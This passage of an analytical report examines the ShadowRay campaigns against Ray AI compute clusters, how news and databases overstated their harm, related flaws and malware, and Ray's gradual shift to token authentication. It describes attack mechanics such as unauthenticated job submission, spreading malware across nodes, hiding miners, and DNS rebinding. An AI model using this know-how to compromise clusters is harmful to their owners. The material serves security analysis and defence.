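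VentureBeat made the largest claim about the campaign's size. It first wrote that thousands of companies use Ray, and two paragraphs later that the flaw had let attackers exploit "thousands of companies'" AI workloads, passwords and tokens. Oligo had written only that thousands of companies were exposed. In an April follow-up, VentureBeat repeated that attackers had gained access to thousands of companies' workloads and also reported Censys's figure of 315 hosts, without commenting on the difference.

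The most serious change in the coverage concerns the AI models. Oligo Security wrote that attackers had compromised AI workloads, "meaning an attacker could affect an AI model's integrity or accuracy", steal models or infect them during training. Oligo was describing what the access made possible, and it reported no altered model. Some outlets kept this distinction. Security Boulevard's *Hundreds of Clusters Attacked Due to Unpatched Flaw in Ray AI Framework* (2024) describes compromises that "could lead to stolen or infected models".

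Others reported that attackers had tampered with AI models, not just that they could have. According to the OECD entry's summary of the Ars Technica article, attackers exploited the flaw to "tamper with AI models" and steal credentials, and the harm was "realized and ongoing, not merely potential". That summary is machine-written, so it is poor evidence of Ars Technica's exact words, but other sources made the same claim. Techzine wrote that the attacks had "led to manipulated models", and R Street Institute, a think tank, wrote that the incident had allowed attackers to "corrupt AI models".

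Oligo researcher Lumelsky contradicted them. He told Help Net Security that the impact could have been enormous "if the attackers had chosen instead to create malicious models", which, as far as he knew, they had not done.

Oligo is partly responsible for the confusion about stolen data because it referred to a leaked trove without specifying who had leaked what to whom. The Record wrote that "the hackers leaked a trove of sensitive information", while SecurityWeek reported that the attackers had stolen a trove that included database credentials, tokens and password hashes. Of these, Oligo had shown attackers reading only the password hashes.

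### The OECD and MITRE entries

The OECD's incident monitor, which collects news about harm from AI, classifies the ShadowRay attacks as an incident, where harm has occurred, rather than a hazard, where it might occur. Its entry draws on nine articles, including those in Forbes, Ars Technica and VentureBeat. Software writes the monitor's explanations, and the OECD warns that they do not represent its official views.

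The classification is right, because mining on other people's machines is enough harm to justify it. The explanation is less reliable, because it presents the theft of AI models as an established fact and extends the attacks to "thousands of companies". It also attributes the harm partly to a malfunction, although Ray was running jobs as its developers intended. The part on TechTarget's article includes the claim that "independent researchers confirm active exploitation", but those researchers were Oligo's, and TechTarget had no second team to confirm their findings.

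MITRE ATT&CK added its entry for the campaign on 2 December 2024. The entry lists the same three sectors as Oligo's opening summary and cites no other source. It dates the last sighting of the campaign to March 2024, but that is when Oligo published its report, so the date is not evidence that the attacks stopped then.

The accounts of ShadowRay in a newspaper, an OECD database and a MITRE catalogue are all based on Oligo Security's research, so they are not independent confirmation of the facts.

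### Whether it was the first attack of its kind

Oligo Security called ShadowRay the "first known instance" of real attackers exploiting AI workloads through vulnerabilities in modern AI infrastructure. The Record and VentureBeat quoted this as the researchers' claim, and MITRE ATT&CK attributes it to "security researchers". R Street Institute left out the mention of vulnerabilities and used "The First Known Attack Targeting AI Workloads" in the title of its piece.

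The broader version is false, because Microsoft's *Misconfigured Kubeflow workloads are a security risk* (2020) describes a very similar campaign four years earlier. Kubeflow is a set of tools for running machine learning on Kubernetes. In April 2020, Microsoft noticed the same suspicious container image, which contained XMRig, on many clusters, most of which ran Kubeflow. Kubeflow's dashboard was by default reachable only from inside the cluster, but Microsoft believed that some users had changed a service's type to LoadBalancer for convenience. This exposed the dashboard to the internet and let anyone use it to start containers. The attack affected tens of clusters.

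A second campaign followed in May 2021. Weizman, a security researcher at Microsoft, reported that attackers had again used exposed Kubeflow dashboards, this time to run miners inside official images of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. Such images are common on these clusters, so they attract little suspicion. Because the attackers struck many clusters at the same moment, Weizman inferred that they had scanned for targets beforehand and kept a list. They also ran a container that checked which processors and GPUs each victim had.

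The Record had covered that campaign in *Microsoft: ML infrastructure under attack from cryptomining gangs again* (Cimpanu, 2021), which reported the attacks of both years. In 2024 it quoted Oligo's "first known" claim without mentioning those earlier attacks.

Oligo's narrower wording is only slightly easier to defend. Microsoft blamed misconfiguration for the Kubeflow attacks and cited no CVE, whereas the Ray flaw had a CVE number and a severity score. On this reading, ShadowRay was the first known case of attackers exploiting a catalogued vulnerability in AI infrastructure. But Anyscale also called the exposed Ray clusters misconfigured and denied that there was a vulnerability. In both cases, strangers could reach a control panel that ran whatever they sent to it. If Ray's missing login was a vulnerability, it is hard to see why an open Kubeflow dashboard was not one too.

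Two outside experts discussed earlier attacks at the time in SC Media's *Flaw in Ray AI framework potentially leaks sensitive data of workloads*. Saumitra Das of the security company Qualys pointed out that attackers had got into AI workloads before, for example through exposed Jupyter notebooks, web pages in which programmers write and run code. John Gallagher of Viakoo Labs agreed, but thought Ray's capabilities set this attack apart because it was probably the first to give attackers datasets, models and tokens for outside services together with such powerful computers. Microsoft's accounts of the Kubeflow campaigns focus on the mining and do not list what else was on the clusters, so they don't show whether he was right.

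## New attacks and the arrival of authentication, April 2024 to December 2026

Anyscale's first remedy for the ShadowRay attacks did not change Ray's job interface. In late March 2024, the company released a tool that lets owners check whether strangers can connect to their clusters, and planned to include it in Ray 2.11 the following month.

### A checker for open ports

The checker consists of a script and a small web server that Anyscale runs. The script runs on one of the cluster's nodes and sends the server the numbers of all the ports Ray is using. The server then tries to connect to each port at the address the message came from. This test is more reliable than reading Ray's settings because it also takes into account any firewalls between the server and the cluster.

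If the server can't connect to any of the ports, the script prints "OK". That result applies only to those ports at that address. The test can miss rerouted ports, as Anyscale mentioned, and it checks the wrong address if a cluster sends traffic from one address and receives it at another, for example through a load balancer. A test from the internet also doesn't show who can connect from the office network.

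"WARNING" means that something responded. The server doesn't check whether it was Ray or whether it required a login, so the owner still has to investigate.

The checker helps only owners who think of running it, and those who believe their cluster is safe have little reason to.

### ShadowRay 2.0

In early November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz discovered a second, more elaborate campaign against Ray clusters, which they described on 18 November. They thought it could have been running since September 2024. The new attackers used the name IronErn440 and kept their scripts in a public repository on the code-hosting site GitLab. The researchers could compare successive versions of the scripts as well as read the job histories of hacked clusters, so their account of how the malware worked is better supported than the one from 2024.

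The attackers used Ray's scheduler to spread through a cluster. Their program listed all working nodes and scheduled a copy of the malware on each, using a standard feature that lets programmers choose where a task runs. They did not need another flaw or a stolen password, because anyone who can submit a job to Ray can use all of its nodes.

The malware then counted the processors and claimed about 60 per cent of them for mining, probably so that the owner's work would continue and nobody would investigate. On one cluster with more than a thousand nodes, the researchers saw 60 per cent of the capacity running at full load. The miners had the names of ordinary system processes. On one machine, Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle while 23.9 GB of their memory was in use.

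Several groups were competing for the same clusters. IronErn440's scripts stopped other groups' miners and changed firewall rules to keep rivals out. The researchers also found a tool for overloading websites, aimed at a port that mining pools commonly use, so the targets may have been competitors. A reverse shell or miner on a hacked cluster is therefore not enough to attribute the attack to IronErn440.

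Hacked clusters also searched for new targets by sending test jobs to other Ray dashboards. Each job that ran contacted an Interactsh address, as in the 2024 attacks. According to the researchers, the attacker saw the contact and sent the full malware, and the new cluster then joined the search. The researchers called this both a "self-propagating worm" and "worm-like". The second term fits better unless the attackers had automated their own part, because a worm, strictly defined, copies itself without anyone's help.

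Infected machines fetched the latest script from GitLab every 15 minutes, so the attackers could update all of them by editing one file. This also let GitLab interrupt the campaign by removing the account and repository, which it did on 5 November after a report from Oligo. The attackers had a new repository on GitHub by 10 November. GitHub blocked that account on 17 November, and the attackers opened another within two hours. Lumelsky and Elbaz took the speed as a sign that the campaign was automated, but a person could easily open an account by hand in that time.

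### Signs of AI-written code

The article's title says that the attackers "Turn AI Against Itself". The evidence for this is that a language model had probably written some of their scripts. The code contained unnecessary explanations and status messages, and one comment about suppressing warnings read like the answer to a request. The attackers later removed the comments, and the researchers thought they had probably used a language model for that too.

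These signs make the inference reasonable, though people also write needless comments. Even if it is correct, Lumelsky and Elbaz showed only that a model helped write code, not that it chose the victims or directed the attack. The attackers could read error messages from failed jobs in Ray's logs and correct their scripts, which a person can do with or without a model.

### A database password and a 240 GB archive

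In 2024, Oligo had shown attackers reading password hashes but had not shown them taking anything else. In the new campaign, Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote, attackers had "discovered and exfiltrated" credentials for a MySQL database behind a live application. The credentials came from the environment variables and configuration files of Ray jobs and gave unrestricted access to the database. This is the most specific claim of theft in either of Oligo's accounts. The researchers did not report that anyone had used the credentials, and described only what an intruder could do with the database.

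A server on another system had access to a network drive with a 240 GB compressed archive of source code, AI models and datasets. The researchers said the archive contained everything the company had worked on for the past few years. They described it as exposed but did not report that anyone had copied it. Copying it would take about half an hour at one gigabit per second.

Their claim that the archive would expand to "petabytes" is almost certainly wrong. Even one petabyte would mean that the files had been compressed by a factor of more than 4,000, which is implausible for a mixture of code, models and datasets.

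### The figure of 230,000 exposed servers

Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet, citing Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Elsewhere in the same article they gave the number as "over 200,000". They had confirmed only "a portion" of the servers as vulnerable or compromised, and did not say how large a portion. Some of the others were honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to attract and observe attackers, so it is wrong to describe all 230,000 servers as compromised.

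The growth they reported is also hard to interpret. They recalled a few thousand exposed servers in 2024, but a caption says the number grew tenfold, which would mean at least 20,000 in 2024. The figure of 230,000 is about 730 times the 315 hosts that Censys counted 20 months earlier, in March 2024.

Ray became more popular in that time, but it seems unlikely that the number of careless owners grew that fast, especially after the publicity of 2024. The two search engines may also identify Ray differently, which could explain part of the increase. Honeypots could account for another part, perhaps a large one. A new count by Censys's method would have measured growth better. Shodan's figure of 230,000 is best read as an upper limit on the number of real, open clusters it found, which is unknown.

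### A token that users had to switch on

Three days after Oligo's article, *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) announced the authentication that Anyscale had promised in 2023. The feature arrived in Ray 2.52.0. Oligo's article is very unlikely to have prompted it, because it must have taken longer than three days to build.

A token is a secret string used in place of a password. The owner sets one token for the whole cluster when starting it, and every node and every user's program needs a copy. According to Ray's *Token Authentication*, a program sends the token with each request to the dashboard, the Jobs API or the services that control the cluster, and Ray refuses the request if the token is missing or does not match the cluster's. Someone who opens the dashboard in a browser enters the token once, and the browser keeps it for up to 30 days.

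This would have stopped the attacks of 2024 at their first step. It has limits, though:

- Everyone uses the same token, so an owner still can't let one person view the dashboard without also letting them run code.
- The token never expires, and Ray stores it by default in an unencrypted file.
- Over an unencrypted connection, anyone who can intercept the traffic can read the token. Ray's developers therefore still warn users not to expose a cluster directly to the internet without encryption.

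The larger problem was that Ray 2.52.0 did not use tokens unless the owner switched them on. Saglam had written that the feature would "ship as an opt-out", which normally means on by default. The problem soon received its own CVE number. GitLab's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), an advisory of 27 November, describes it as an insecure default that lets a remote attacker run code. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* credits the finding to Leitschuh, who had earlier persuaded Google to correct OSV, and rates its severity 9.3 out of 10.

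On 17 December 2025, MITRE amended the record for CVE-2023-48022 to add that users of version 2.52.0 and later "can choose to use token authentication" within a strictly controlled network. MITRE kept the record's "disputed" tag. The addition, which NVD reproduces, fits Anyscale's position because it describes the token as an extra for networks that are already closed.

### The flaw that worked through a browser

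Ray 2.52.0 also fixed CVE-2025-62593, a different flaw that let a malicious website run commands on a developer's computer, even if the developer's Ray was not reachable from the internet. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) explains how two weaknesses combined to make this possible.

Ray had tried to block requests from web pages by checking the User-Agent, the text a browser sends to identify itself. It refused any request whose User-Agent began with "Mozilla", as it does in common browsers. But in Firefox and Safari, a script on a web page could change the User-Agent. Chrome did not allow this, so the attack did not work there.

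The attacker also had to use DNS rebinding to get around a browser rule that stops a page on one site from communicating freely with another. The developer opens a page on a domain that the attacker controls, and the attacker then changes the domain's address to point to the developer's own machine. Because the domain name is still the same, the browser lets the page's script continue, but its requests now go to Ray on that machine. A malicious advertisement could do the same without the developer clicking on anything.

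On 17 August 2026, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added this flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and gave federal civilian agencies until 20 August to deal with it. Saglam called the listing accurate but did not describe any of the attacks.

CISA does not appear to have added CVE-2023-48022 to its list, despite Oligo's two accounts of its exploitation. NVD's entry showed no listing in June 2026, and the August addition seems to be the only Ray flaw on CISA's list. CISA assessed CVE-2023-48022 in the CVE record on 29 March 2024, three days after Oligo's first report. It rated exploitation only as "poc" (proof of concept), meaning that a working method of attack is public. It also found that attackers can automate the attack and gain total control.

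| | CVE-2023-48022 | CVE-2025-62593 |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Direct request to an open port | Malicious web page in the developer's browser |
| Typical target | A cluster that others can reach over a network | Ray on a developer's own computer |
| Anyscale's view | Intended behaviour | A vulnerability |
| Remedy | Close the network and require a token | Upgrade to Ray 2.52.0 or later |
| On CISA's list | Apparently not | Since 17 August 2026 |

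Owners who upgraded to Ray 2.52.0 to meet CISA's deadline removed the browser flaw, but their job interface stayed open to anyone on the network unless they also turned on token authentication.

The new protection against web pages was also incomplete. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026) describes another flaw in versions up to 2.53.0 that let a web page delete jobs or shut down Ray's service for running models. Ray blocked browser requests that submit or change something, but not requests that delete. Version 2.54.0 fixed this. The advisory reports no attacks.

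### PCPJack and the closed network

Attackers with other aims had meanwhile added Ray to their targets. SentinelLABS's *PCPJack* describes malware that steals passwords, keys and tokens from cloud systems and spreads between machines. SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, discovered the malware on 28 April 2026. It is called PCPJack because it removes the tools of TeamPCP, a group known for attacks on widely used software earlier that year.

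PCPJack attacks several services, including Ray, Docker and Kubernetes. To attack Ray, it looks for machines that answer on port 8265 and submits a job that collects credentials and installs the malware. The attackers in both ShadowRay campaigns mined cryptocurrency, but SentinelLABS found no miner in any of the PCPJack operators' tools. It thought they probably meant to sell the stolen credentials or use them for fraud, spam or extortion. A second set of tools on the same server also searched for OpenAI and Anthropic keys.

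PCPJack looks for Ray clusters on the internet and inside its victims' networks. A cluster behind a firewall is therefore at risk if the malware infects another machine that can reach it, for instance through an outdated WordPress plugin. Bishop Fox warned in 2023 of attacks from a local network, and malware built to carry them out weakens Anyscale's case for relying on the network alone for security.

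Requiring a token would block the job that PCPJack submits, unless the malware had already found the token. PCPJack searches home directories for files containing secrets, and Ray's token is stored unencrypted in a file in one of those directories. The malware also reads Kubernetes secrets, where KubeRay keeps its tokens. SentinelLABS did not report that PCPJack looks for Ray tokens specifically.

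These findings come from the malware's code, which shows what its author built it to do. SentinelLABS found PCPJack available for download on the attackers' server but did not report any Ray cluster that it had entered. The malware is therefore good evidence that criminals wanted the credentials on Ray clusters, but it does not show how many they obtained.

### Tokens by default

In August 2026, nine months after Ray 2.52.0 was released, Saglam still described token authentication as "currently opt-in". Anyscale was working to make it the default, but Saglam gave no date. Token authentication then became the default in two stages.

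Ray 2.59 turned on token authentication for local clusters. When a developer's script starts Ray on a single machine, Ray now creates and uses a token automatically. This protects against attacks through the browser, since a malicious web page cannot read or guess the token.

It gives much less protection to the kind of cluster that ShadowRay's attackers entered. Owners usually start the head node of a multi-machine cluster with a separate command. In 2.59, that command uses a token if it finds one on the machine. Otherwise, as on a newly rented machine, Ray prints a warning and starts the cluster without authentication.

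Ray 2.61 is to close this gap. According to its documentation, the command will fail if there is no token, so the owner will have to create one and copy it to every node. Ray's tool for launching clusters on rented machines will do this automatically. An owner will still be able to switch authentication off, but must do so on every node and in every program that connects. The head node will then log a warning that anyone who can reach its ports can run code on it.

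Some owners may run Ray with authentication off because they already have a proxy with a login in front of the dashboard, as Bishop Fox and Oligo advised. They may have to adjust that proxy, because with authentication off, Ray 2.61 will reject requests that contain the standard HTTP Authorization header. A proxy that adds this header will have to remove it before passing the request on.

On 29 November 2026, the newest version of Ray on PyPI, the public repository from which most users install Python software, was 2.60.1. A user who installed that version and started a head node without first creating a token still got a cluster that accepted jobs from anyone who could reach it.
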